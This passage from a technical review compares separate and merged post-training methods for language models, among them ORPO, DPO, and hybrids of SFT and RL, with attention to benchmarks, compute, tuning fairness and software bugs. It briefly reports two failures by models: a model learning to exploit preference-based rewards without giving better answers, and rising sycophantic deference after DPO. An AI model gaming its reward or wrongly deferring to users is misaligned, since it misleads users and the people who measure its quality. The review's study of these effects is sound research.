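The data probably matter most. In Fernando and colleagues' experiment, the second stage used weaker answers than the first, so it could erase good behavior the model had already learned. Gorbatovski and colleagues used UltraFeedback's chosen answers in both stages, so the second stage was unlikely to undo the first.

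Forgetting was more likely in Fernando and colleagues' experiment because they used the same learning rate for both stages. Gorbatovski and colleagues cut theirs from 6e-6 to 5e-7 when they switched to ORPO's preference term, which limits how far the second stage can move the model.

ORPO also differs from Fernando and colleagues' joint methods in that it uses neither a separate SFT dataset nor a reference model. A failure of its merged loss therefore would not show that joint training fails in general.

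The forgetting theorem adds little to the disagreement, since it concerns DPO followed by SFT and measures losses instead of the quality of answers.

Running both merged methods and both two-stage versions on matching data and then on conflicting data would settle much of this. For now, separate stages seem the better choice when the preference pairs cover the same kinds of request as the SFT examples, in a similar or better style. If the SFT examples cover something the pairs don't, mixing some of them into the second stage is a sensible precaution.

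### What developers of open models do

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 keep the stages separate, and several add more. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a three-stage recipe carried over from the earlier Tülu 3 project. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3 3B* and the *Motif 2.6B Technical Report* (2025) describe smaller models trained without a final reinforcement learning stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account, covering a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public data and code.

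| Model | Stages after initial pretraining, in order |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | Mid-training, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with checked answers |
| SmolLM3 | Mid-training on reasoning text, SFT, anchored preference optimisation (a relative of DPO) |
| Motif 2.6B | SFT, DPO on one set of pairs, DPO on another |
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | Mid-training, SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning with checked answers |
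| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Mid-training, reinforcement learning with checked answers |

Mid-training is a late part of pretraining that uses smaller, carefully selected datasets. A newer recipe changes the order of the later stages. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter version goes through reinforcement learning first, then DPO, and then self-distillation to align it with the project's charter. In self-distillation, the model supplies its own training signal.

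Ettinger and colleagues published scores after each stage. These are for the first version of Olmo 3 Think with 32 billion parameters.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 |

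Most scores rose at each stage, but DPO lowered the score on precise instructions by about three points, and reinforcement learning lowered the chat score by about four. The team also found that reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT. That is evidence for a separate preference stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, although the comparison did not include a merged run.

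The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) reports that the preference stage raised SmolLM3's scores by 15 to 20 points on tests such as IFEval. As with Olmo 3, this shows that preference training improved on SFT alone, but a merged run might also have done so.

Popularity is weak evidence that separate stages are best, partly because teams copy one another. OLMo 2 took its three stages from Tülu 3, and Olmo 3 kept them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) recommends starting from a proven recipe and changing nothing without testing it first. This is sensible advice, but teams that follow it can keep a stage for years without anyone comparing it with the alternative. The same guide warns that technical reports describe only what worked. A team that tried ORPO and abandoned it would probably not mention it, so readers usually can't tell from a report whether the team rejected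 ORPO or never tried it.

The form of the data also favours separate stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe without the reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million SFT examples and only 150,000 preference pairs. The SFT data included about 228,000 examples of tool use, and the preference data had none. ORPO learns only from pairs, so it could not use most of this data. A developer who wanted a single stage would need either a method that handles both kinds of data, such as alternating between SFT and preference steps, or millions of newly created rejected answers.

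Separate stages make faults easier to trace, a practical advantage that benchmark scores do not capture. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrongly deferred to the user. The rate more than doubled during the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Because the SFT model was available, the researchers could rerun DPO from it with different parts of the preference data. Pairs made by contrasting a large model's answers with a small one's caused more of the problem than pairs that GPT had judged.

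Recent base models also make one-stage and two-stage training harder to tell apart. Olmo 3's mid-training data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, and SmolLM3's mid-training used 140 billion tokens of reasoning text. Olmo 3 RL-Zero has no SFT stage, but its base model had already been trained on many examples of the kind that SFT would provide. A merged run starting from such a model might depend less on its SFT term than one starting from Llama 3.1, and the nine-point gap could be smaller.

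## How differences in data and compute distort the comparison

The best-known evidence for single-stage training is that a model Hong and colleagues trained with ORPO tied with Zephyr. Both models started from Mistral 7B, but their training differed in much more than the number of stages. Some of the differences make ORPO's result more impressive, while others make it less certain.

### The ORPO and Zephyr comparison

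Hong and colleagues released two Mistral models, and the tie involves Mistral-ORPO-α. According to its download page, *Mistral-ORPO-⍺ (7B)*, they used the version of UltraFeedback that Tunstall and colleagues had prepared for Zephyr, so the preference pairs were the same apart from some filtering. The table compares the rest, with standard errors after the ± signs.

| | Mistral-ORPO-α | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|
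| SFT data | None | About 200,000 UltraChat dialogues |
| Passes over the data | One | One of SFT, three of DPO |
| Peak learning rate | 8e-6 | 2e-5 for SFT, 5e-7 for DPO |
| Tuning | Lambda of 0.1, with 0.5 and 1.0 also tried | One to three passes tried for each stage; beta of 0.1 |
| Source of AlpacaEval scores | Hong and colleagues' own test | Public leaderboard |
| AlpacaEval 2 (%) | 11.33 ± 0.97 | 10.99 ± 0.96 |
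| First version of AlpacaEval (%) | 87.92 ± 1.14 | 90.60 ± 1.03 |
| MT-Bench | 7.23 | 7.34 |

The results show no measurable difference between Hong and colleagues' model and Zephyr, although Hong and colleagues write that theirs outperforms it. Their model leads by 0.34 points on AlpacaEval 2, with a standard error of about 1.4. If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about four times in five. Zephyr is slightly ahead on the other two tests.

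The other model, Mistral-ORPO-β, was trained on cleaned preference pairs (61,000, according to its download page, *Mistral-ORPO-β (7B)*), so it is a less direct match for Zephyr.

The ORPO paper also understates the size of Zephyr's SFT set. It gives 20,000 UltraChat dialogues, but Tunstall and colleagues report about 200,000, and the filtered dataset contains 207,865. The correct figure strengthens Hong and colleagues' case, because ORPO matched Zephyr without UltraChat.

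ORPO's tie with DPO is more impressive because ORPO used less data and trained for less time. After one pass of DPO, Tunstall and colleagues' model scored 86.07% on the first version of AlpacaEval and 7.00 on MT-Bench. ORPO's scores fall between these and the model's scores after three passes. So with one pass each over the preference pairs, ORPO did at least as well as DPO, and it did so without training on UltraChat.

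Tuning distorts the comparison in the opposite direction, since a better-tuned Zephyr might have won. Tunstall and colleagues report results only for a beta of 0.1, and Liu, Liu and Cohan later got better results from a Mistral-based model at 0.01.

The leaderboard score doesn't clearly favour either model, but it adds uncertainty because different people running the same test can use different prompt formats, sampling settings or versions of the judge. Both models seem to have been sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which would rule out one such difference.

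Meng and colleagues later made almost the same comparison with a better-tuned DPO model. They followed the Zephyr recipe on Mistral 7B, but made only one pass over the pairs and tuned the learning rate and beta. Their ORPO entry for base Mistral is the released Mistral-ORPO-β, which had no separate SFT stage, although their other experiments started ORPO from SFT models. After length correction, ORPO scored 14.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and DPO scored 15.1%, another tie. On Arena-Hard, DPO led by 10.4% to 7.0%, which is probably more than noise. ORPO may therefore match DPO on everyday requests but do worse on harder technical ones.

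### Counting the compute

The computation each recipe needs can be estimated roughly by assuming that all answers are equally long, that a forward pass over one answer takes one unit, and that a backward pass takes two. An SFT example then takes 3 units. A preference pair takes 6 units with ORPO, which runs both passes on both answers, and 8 with DPO, which adds two forward passes through the reference model.

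| Training | Calculation | Units |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO, one pass over 61,000 pairs | 61,000 × 6 | 366,000 |
| ORPO, two passes | 2 × 61,000 × 6 | 732,000 |
| SFT on 208,000 dialogues, then one pass of DPO | 208,000 × 3 + 61,000 × 8 | 1,112,000 |
| SFT on 208,000 dialogues, then three passes of DPO | 208,000 × 3 + 3 × 61,000 × 8 | 2,088,000 |
| SFT on the 61,000 chosen answers, then ORPO's preference term | 61,000 × 3 + 61,000 × 6 | 549,000 |

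One pass of ORPO takes about a third as much compute as SFT on UltraChat followed by one pass of DPO. It takes less than a fifth as much as Zephyr's training, which used three passes of DPO. Most of the saving over Zephyr comes from leaving out UltraChat (624,000 units) and the two extra passes over the pairs (732,000). Not using a reference model saves another 366,000.

When both approaches use only the preference pairs, the single-stage run can use more compute. In the experiment by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO's merged loss did best with two passes, which by this count took a third more compute than SFT on the chosen answers followed by one pass of ORPO's preference term. The merged run still scored about nine points lower, so a lack of compute can't explain its result.

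These figures are approximate. UltraChat dialogues have several turns and are probably longer than UltraFeedback answers, which would mean Zephyr used even more compute. Hong and colleagues padded every UltraFeedback example to 2,048 tokens, whereas Tunstall and colleagues packed several SFT examples into each sequence of that length, so some of ORPO's computing time went to padding. The count also leaves out the resources used to create the data.

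Caching reduces ORPO's advantage. Because DPO's reference model is frozen, the log-probabilities it gives to a fixed set of answers never change. A developer can compute them once, store two numbers per pair, and then remove the reference model from memory.

Caching the reference model's outputs saves memory but no computation in a single pass, because the reference model still has to process every answer once. Over three passes, caching reduces the compute per pair from 24 units to 20, compared with 18 for ORPO. It saves more in a search for good settings, because every run can reuse the cached outputs. Twelve runs of one pass each take 96 units per pair without caching and 74 with it, compared with 72 for ORPO, so caching reduces ORPO's saving from 25% to less than 3%.

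This works only while the pairs and the reference model stay the same. If the developer samples new answers during training, the reference model must process those too.

Measured savings also vary, so a saving measured on one model and one machine may not carry over to another. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, timed DPO and SimPO, which has no reference model, on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. SimPO took 30% less time at 1.5 billion parameters (14 minutes against 20), about 8% less at 3 billion and 7 billion, and the same time at 0.5 billion.

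### Unequal tuning

Hong and colleagues tuned ORPO and their DPO baselines unevenly. They allowed ORPO up to ten passes over the data and DPO three. They used a different lambda for each of their three larger models, but kept DPO's beta at 0.1 throughout. Their learning rate for DPO was 5e-6, ten times Zephyr's and five times the highest rate that Meng and colleagues tried.

A rate that high may have damaged the DPO models, which would make ORPO look better than it is. But it can't fully explain the weak Phi-2 and Llama-2 baselines, because those models were already poor after SFT alone.

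Meng and colleagues warn that earlier work may have underestimated the importance of tuning, and they tuned every method. But the ranges they list allow 48 combinations of settings for SimPO, their own method, compared with 16 for ORPO and 12 for DPO.

A larger search is more likely to find good settings, but chance is also more likely to inflate its best score. Suppose all settings are equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 12 runs will then be 1.6 points above the true value, and the best of 48 will be 2.2 points above it. The difference of 0.6 points is small, but many published improvements are not much larger.

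Gorbatovski and colleagues tried 24 settings for each merged method and three for each second-stage version, so this kind of luck favoured the merged methods. Under the same assumptions, it would give a merged method an advantage of about 1.1 points. A larger search therefore does not explain the two-stage model's lead.

Searching the same range of learning rates for every method doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. Meng and colleagues searched learning rates from 3e-7 to 1e-6 for all methods. Hong and colleagues had used 8e-6 for ORPO, and Gorbatovski and colleagues found that the full ORPO loss did best at 1e-6, the highest rate they tried, even after SFT. The ORPO models that Meng and colleagues trained themselves may have needed a higher rate than the search included.

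### Models that are already instruction-tuned

Many experiments start from a model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions. The choice of starting model can matter more than the method. In Meng and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 26.0% before they trained it. When they started from the base version of Llama 3, none of the methods they tested exceeded 22.0%.

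Meng and colleagues note that Meta did not disclose how it trained the instruction-tuned model, so the model may already have been through preference training. Running ORPO on such a model could be the third or fourth stage of training.

Differences in data and compute distort Li's results for ORPO. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct model with each of 20 preference losses, mostly at their published default settings, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. ORPO had the highest average accuracy, 53.9%, compared with 49.8% for DPO, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

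Li started from instruction-tuned models because most practitioners do. This is a sensible way to compare losses for further training, but it provides no evidence that ORPO can replace a separate SFT stage, because the models had already been through one.

The starting model can also change together with the data. When Meng and colleagues moved from the base version of Llama 3 to the instruction-tuned one, DPO's lead over ORPO grew from 6.0 points to 11.8. They also replaced the original UltraFeedback answers with answers sampled from the instruction-tuned model. The wider gap could come from the stronger starting model, the new answers or both.

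### Judges and answer length

In their experiments with small OPT models, Hong and colleagues judged the outputs with a reward model they had trained on the same preference dataset as the OPT models. If that dataset's labels favour some feature that has little to do with quality, ORPO and DPO can learn the feature, and the reward model will give higher scores to answers that have it. The SFT models learned only from the chosen answers, so ORPO's large wins over them may be somewhat exaggerated.

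The Zephyr comparison has a milder version of this problem. GPT-4 labelled the pairs, and a later GPT-4 model graded the answers. Zephyr and the ORPO model both learned from those labels, so much of the bias should cancel out. ORPO may have benefited slightly more, because it imitated only answers GPT-4 had rated best, while Zephyr's SFT answers came from ChatGPT.

Human votes can check the judge's scores. Meng and colleagues used SimPO to train Gemma-2-9B-it, a nine-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model from Google. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, well above the 55.0% of a version of GPT-4 Turbo. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote, the same training moved the model from 36th place to 25th. The improvement was real, but the judge's scores made the model look stronger than the human votes did.

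Answer length can reverse a ranking. Like ORPO, CPO (contrastive preference optimisation) adds an SFT loss to a preference loss and needs no reference model. In Meng and colleagues' experiments, CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Mistral model.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
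|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 28.8 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| DPO | 24.9 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| ORPO | 24.9 | 24.5 | 20.8 |

CPO is four points ahead of DPO on the raw win rate but three points behind after length correction. It also had the highest Arena-Hard score, and Meng and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's lack of a length penalty may favour long answers. The original scores for Mistral-ORPO-α and Zephyr were raw win rates, so a difference in answer length could have hidden or created a gap between them.

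### Single training runs

The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 describe the uncertainty in testing one finished model. They don't show how much the score would change if the developer retrained the model with a different random seed, which changes, for example, the order of the data. Hong and colleagues and Tunstall and colleagues each report one final model per recipe, so the size of this variation is unknown.

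Li's study shows how easily researchers can miss the effect of data order. At first, three DPO runs with different seeds all scored exactly 51.18% on GSM8K. Because of a bug, the program that shuffled the data always used its default seed, so all three runs had processed the same examples in the same order.

Li retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter models with the bug fixed. DPO's three scores ranged from 48.2% to 49.6%, all below the original figure. SimPO's average fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, with scores between 36.9% and 41.1%. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in seed scored 16.45% and 12.43%.

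Three runs are also too few to measure the variation reliably. DPO's standard deviation was 0.6 points across the three corrected runs at 1.5 billion parameters, but 2.3 points across five runs in another part of the study.

If AlpacaEval 2 scores also varied between training runs with a standard deviation of two points, the 95% range for ORPO's lead over Zephyr would run from about −6 to +6 points. Either method could then be clearly better without the published comparison showing it. Gorbatovski and colleagues' result is much more secure, because their nine-point gap would be about three standard errors under the same assumption.

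### A fair test

A fair test would use the same base model and preference pairs for every group of models. One group would train with ORPO in a single stage. A second would go through SFT on the chosen answers and then train with ORPO's preference term. A third, with DPO as the second stage after SFT, would show whether the result depends on ORPO's preference term.

Both approaches should get the same amount of compute. By the earlier count, the two-stage run with 61,000 pairs uses 549,000 units of compute, enough for one and a half passes of single-stage ORPO. Each run's learning-rate schedule should match its length, because stopping a two-pass run early would leave the learning rate too high at the end.

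Hyperparameter search should be equal too. The two-stage approach has hyperparameters in both stages, while the merged loss has a learning rate, a lambda and possibly a beta. Trying the same number of combinations for each approach, counting the SFT settings, would be reasonable as long as researchers widen any range whose best value lies at its edge. They should choose the settings on different prompts from those used in the final evaluation, so that a lucky score during the search doesn't count in the final result.

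They should then train the best version of each approach several times with different seeds. The number of runs depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a common rule of thumb is

runs per method ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)²

With a standard deviation of two points, one or two runs per method are enough to detect a nine-point difference, but a three-point difference takes about seven and a one-point difference takes 64. Claims about small improvements therefore need either more stable training or a much larger budget than most teams have.

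Finally, the test should cover more than chat. In Meng and colleagues' experiments with base Mistral, ORPO and DPO tied on AlpacaEval 2, but ORPO scored 42.2% on the math benchmark GSM8K and DPO scored 21.8%. DPO started from an SFT model that scored 28.1%, so DPO training made the model worse at arithmetic. Meng and colleagues suggest that ORPO's SFT term prevented this. But their ORPO model, unlike the DPO model, wasn't trained on UltraChat, which could explain part of the gap. When both methods started from the instruction-tuned Mistral model, DPO scored higher, at 40.3% to ORPO's 36.9%.

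One extra test is not enough to compare training methods, because the differences between them can be specific to the training task. Li trained models on GSM8K problems using five methods. Their scores differed by 19.3 points on GSM8K but by only 0.5 points on MATH, a set of harder competition problems.

Even when questions have exact answers, a model's score can depend on how those answers are graded. Before Li trained it further, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when only correctly formatted answers counted, and 62.9% under a more lenient rule. Researchers should report both scores, or they may mistake better formatting for better arithmetic.

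Gorbatovski and colleagues come closest to this design. They used the same pairs for both approaches and gave the merged runs more compute and a larger search. But they don't report repeating the training runs for this comparison, and they made it only on chat. Their mathematics experiments covered only the second-stage versions, so a merged run might do better at mathematics than at chat.

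## Merging supervised training with reinforcement learning

For mathematics and code, the second stage is now usually reinforcement learning (RL) on problems whose answers a program can check. In 2025, several teams proposed ways to merge this stage with SFT and reported better results than SFT followed by RL. Much of that advantage came from software bugs and poor settings that had weakened the two-stage baselines, according to a 2026 rerun.

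### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Most of this work uses GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a variant of PPO that needs no value model. For each problem the model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16, and a program gives each answer a reward r, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage measures how it compares with the rest of the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

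Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

SFT on worked solutions makes these wasted groups rarer. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time fails all eight attempts in 92% of groups, compared with 6% for a model that solves it 30% of the time. SFT also teaches the output format that the checking program requires. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of multi-stage agent training, found that on search tasks, RL without prior SFT led to more badly formatted and cut-off outputs.

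### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the return of supervised data

The Chinese company DeepSeek left out SFT altogether when it trained R1-Zero, a model described in its report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The developers applied GRPO directly to their base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning appeared between the required tags. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

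So a strong base model can learn to solve such problems without an SFT stage. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and training only on checkable problems left the model weak at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, the developers put supervised data back in two places:

1. SFT on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning
2. RL on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language
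3. SFT on a mixture of reasoning and general examples
4. RL with checked answers for reasoning and reward models for general requests

The language reward slightly lowered the model's performance, which the developers accepted for the sake of readability. Performance was a second reason for the first SFT stage. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, the developers observed better performance than R1-Zero's when they started from SFT examples. The study also reports that the second SFT dataset had about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 others.

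*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that R1's first SFT dataset included output from R1-Zero, the model trained without SFT, after filtering and correction by human annotators.

### Four merged methods

Merged methods deal with all-wrong groups by giving the model expert solutions during RL. The first two methods below use about 46,000 mathematics problems with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Their main experiments start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model whose pretraining emphasised mathematics.

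In *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) put one expert solution into each GRPO group alongside seven of the model's own answers. Their method, LUFFY, subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. If all seven of the model's answers are wrong, the expert solution has an advantage of 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. If six are right, the advantage falls to 0.125, and if all seven are right, it is zero. The model therefore imitates the expert most on the problems it can't yet solve.

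Apart from a scaling factor, LUFFY maximises

J = Σ f(p) · A (over expert tokens) + Σ GRPO term (over the model's own tokens)

f(p) = p / (p + 0.1)

where p is the model's probability for an expert token. An earlier version used p itself instead of f(p). Tokens the model considered unlikely then had almost no influence, although they may be the steps it most needs to learn. That version improved quickly and then stalled. With f(p), the push on a token's log-probability is strongest when p is 0.1.

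SRFT, from Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SRFT*, adds four losses together:

L = w_SFT · L_SFT + L_expert + w_RL · L_right + L_wrong

L_SFT is the ordinary SFT loss on the expert solution, and L_expert is a term like LUFFY's on the same solution. L_right raises the probability of the model's own correct answers, and L_wrong lowers that of its wrong ones. The two weights depend on the model's entropy H, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

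w_SFT = 0.5 · exp(−H)

w_RL = 0.1 · exp(H)

As entropy rises from 0.3 to 1.5, w_SFT falls from 0.37 to 0.11 and w_RL rises from 0.13 to 0.45. Fu and colleagues want to avoid disrupting an uncertain model with too much imitation, and to stop a confident one from settling on a single way of answering. Fixing w_SFT at 1.0 lowered the average score by 4.0 points, and fixing w_RL at 1.0 lowered it by 2.9. This doesn't show that the weights need to adapt, because the adaptive w_SFT never exceeds 0.5, and a small constant weight might have worked just as well.

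CHORD has a simpler loss. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, use a weighted sum:

L = (1 − μ) · L_GRPO + μ · L_SFT

The weight μ starts high and decays during training. SFT followed by RL is the special case in which μ is 1 at first and then drops to 0. With μ alone, the model fully copied the expert's long-winded style, so Zhang and colleagues also multiplied each expert token's loss by p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model assigns to that token. This reduces the influence of tokens whose probability is already close to 0 or 1.

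The next table shows how strongly each method pushes up the log-probability of one expert token, before multiplying by the advantage in LUFFY or μ in CHORD.

| Model's probability for the token | SFT | LUFFY without f | LUFFY | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

LUFFY gives very unlikely tokens more weight than CHORD does, eight times as much at a probability of 0.01. The starting models may explain the difference. CHORD was applied to instruction-tuned models and was meant to protect an existing style, while LUFFY's main experiments used a base model.

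Hybrid post-training (HPT), from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), switches between the two losses instead of adding them. It uses SFT on a problem if all of the model's answers are wrong and GRPO otherwise. In the paper's theory, both updates have the form A · ∇π / π_ref, with a factor that turns off unstable updates. The probability π_ref depends on the method and isn't always that of a frozen reference model. If π_ref equals π and A is 1, the formula becomes ∇log π, the SFT update.

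All of these teams reported an advantage over two-stage training. LUFFY averaged 50.1% on six mathematics tests, compared with 48.2% for SFT followed by RL, and used 59% as much GPU time. On five of those tests, SRFT averaged 59.5% and its two-stage baseline averaged 54.5%. But that baseline scored only 0.2 points higher than SFT alone, which suggests a problem with one of its stages.

### Rerunning the two-stage baseline

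Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two faults in widely used training software.

The larger fault, which dated from September 2024, was in DeepSpeed, a library many training programs rely on. To save memory, these programs split each batch into micro-batches and add up the gradients before updating the model. When users chose to keep the optimiser's data in ordinary memory instead of on the GPU, DeepSpeed passed on only the first micro-batch's gradient. With eight micro-batches, for example, the model would learn from one eighth of the data.

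The second fault was in how OpenRLHF, another training program, averaged the loss. It took the mean for each small batch and then averaged those means. If one batch had 100 answer tokens and another had 900, each token in the first counted nine times as much as each token in the second.

Limozin and colleagues fixed the faults one at a time and measured the SFT model's average score on six tests. Each figure is the mean of three training runs.

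| SFT software | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both faults | 48.3 |
| Averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimiser fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without DeepSpeed | 53.8 |

The merged methods ran on software that doesn't use DeepSpeed, so the optimiser fault lowered only their baselines' scores. SRFT's baseline had a different problem. Fu and colleagues used a learning rate that was a tenth of the other teams' and a batch twice as large. With those settings, Limozin and colleagues' SFT model scored 48.3% on the same six tests, compared with 53.8% at the usual settings.

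The corrected ranking is almost the reverse of the published one. The table also includes ReLIFT, which alternates RL with SFT on problems the model can't solve, and Prefix-RFT, which has the model continue from the opening of an expert solution. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three tests of science and general knowledge for the same model, and five mathematics tests for Llama-3.1-8B.

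| Method | Qwen, mathematics (%) | Qwen, other subjects (%) | Llama, mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then 500 steps of RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| SFT, then 50 steps of RL | 55.6 | 59.2 | – |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 62.5 | 16.2 |
| HPT | 52.7 | 59.0 | 21.5 |
| SFT alone | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 58.4 | 17.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 | 14.4 |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 56.2 | 15.6 |

On mathematics, SFT alone now beats LUFFY, and adding RL puts the two-stage model 3.8 points ahead of the best merged method. The two-stage scores varied little between runs; the Qwen mathematics average had a standard deviation of 0.3 points. SRFT is still ahead on other subjects.

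Extra compute doesn't explain the result. The version with only 50 steps of RL used about 55% as much computation as LUFFY and still scored 5.5 points higher on mathematics. It used a higher learning rate than the full version to make up for the shorter run.

The gap on Llama is far larger because its pretraining included less mathematics. After SFT, Llama started RL at about 60% of the available reward. With LUFFY and ReLIFT, it started near zero and never exceeded 30%, so for much of the run it could learn little from its own answers.

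The comparison still isn't perfectly even. Limozin and colleagues took most of the merged methods' scores from the original papers, and for Llama some of those papers had used a simpler prompt. Two-stage training probably also repeated each expert solution more often. In Yan and colleagues' original experiment, the two-stage run used 135,000 expert samples, counting repeats, and LUFFY used 64,000. None of the merged methods' developers tried their method after a proper SFT stage, where it might improve the results.

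### How much supervised data helps

A second benchmark also favours separate stages, but mainly because of the data. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, ran SFT on up to 889,000 solutions but trained the merged methods on a subset of 37,000. In early tests, the merged methods had done worse on the full set. The table shows the best average scores for Llama-3.2-3B.

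| Training | Expert solutions | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL alone | None | 3.0 |
| LUFFY | 37,000 | 8.5 |
| HPT | 37,000 | 12.2 |
| SFT alone | 1,000 | 24.2 |
| SFT alone | 102,000 | 53.6 |
| SFT alone | 889,000 | 67.7 |
| SFT, then RL | 889,000 | 68.7 |

RL added only one point to the best SFT model, or 2.7 points with an improved version of the algorithm. Nearly all of the two-stage model's lead therefore came from SFT on a much larger dataset. But SFT on just 1,000 carefully chosen solutions scored twice as high as HPT with 37,000 problems, so the merged methods made poor use of their data.

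The best length for the SFT stage is less clear. Ding and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5-7B could reach 80.7% with unlimited RL after a short SFT stage, and 84.0% after one ten times as long. They recommend continuing SFT until the loss on held-out solutions stops falling. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trained agents to navigate screens, RL worked best after a single pass of SFT and reached lower rewards after longer SFT.

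The best recent evidence for merging comes from Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on text that was 20% mathematics, and applied different kinds of further training to checkpoints saved along the way. Their merged method computes one SFT update and one RL update from the same parameters, each with its own optimiser, and applies their average.

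With one worked solution per problem, the merged method had the highest pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is correct. It also preserved the model's general abilities, while the methods with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points on tests outside mathematics. However, its pass@1, the accuracy of a single answer, was lower than with SFT or RL alone, so the abstract's claim that it outperforms the other methods across metrics is too strong. Pass@1 matters more than pass@32 to someone who reads only one answer.

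In the same study, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL on GSM8K once the model had been pretrained on ten billion tokens. It was less effective on harder competition problems until Bansal and colleagues added another ten billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining data. Like the R1-Zero and Llama results, this suggests that the need for an SFT stage depends on what the base model has already learned.

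### What carries over to preference training

Adding a plain SFT term hurt performance in both settings. In one of Yan and colleagues' control experiments, RL with an added SFT loss scored 40.1%, while RL alone scored 45.5%. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that ORPO did much better in the second stage without its SFT term. LUFFY, CHORD and HPT reduce imitation as training proceeds or as the model starts to succeed. ORPO keeps lambda fixed, but it could use a schedule like CHORD's.

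The software faults may matter for preference training too. DeepSpeed's optimiser fault also affected TRL and Llama-Factory, two general-purpose training libraries, when users chose the same memory-saving option. The fault came too late to affect Zephyr (2023), but it may have weakened the SFT stage in later experiments that used that option.

The very large gap on Llama probably doesn't carry over to preference training. GRPO learns nothing when all of a model's answers are wrong, but DPO and ORPO learn from every pair of answers in a fixed dataset, even if the model couldn't have generated either one. A merged preference run can therefore make progress from the first step. The value of a large SFT dataset may not carry over either, since chat models got most of the benefit from a small part of UltraChat.

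Rewards for open-ended answers are also easier to exploit. In R1's final stage, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the model to score well without giving better answers. A long second stage that works when answers can be checked may do harm when a reward model or a judge supplies the score.

GRAO (group relative alignment optimisation) is an attempt to bring a merged method of this kind to preference data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Align, Aligning to Learn*, took prompts and chosen answers from HH-RLHF and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each of the model's eight answers was better than the chosen one. Training maximises the average over those answers of

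A_i · ℓ(o_i) + β · A_y · ℓ(y) + λ · A_i · (ℓ(o_i) − ℓ(y))

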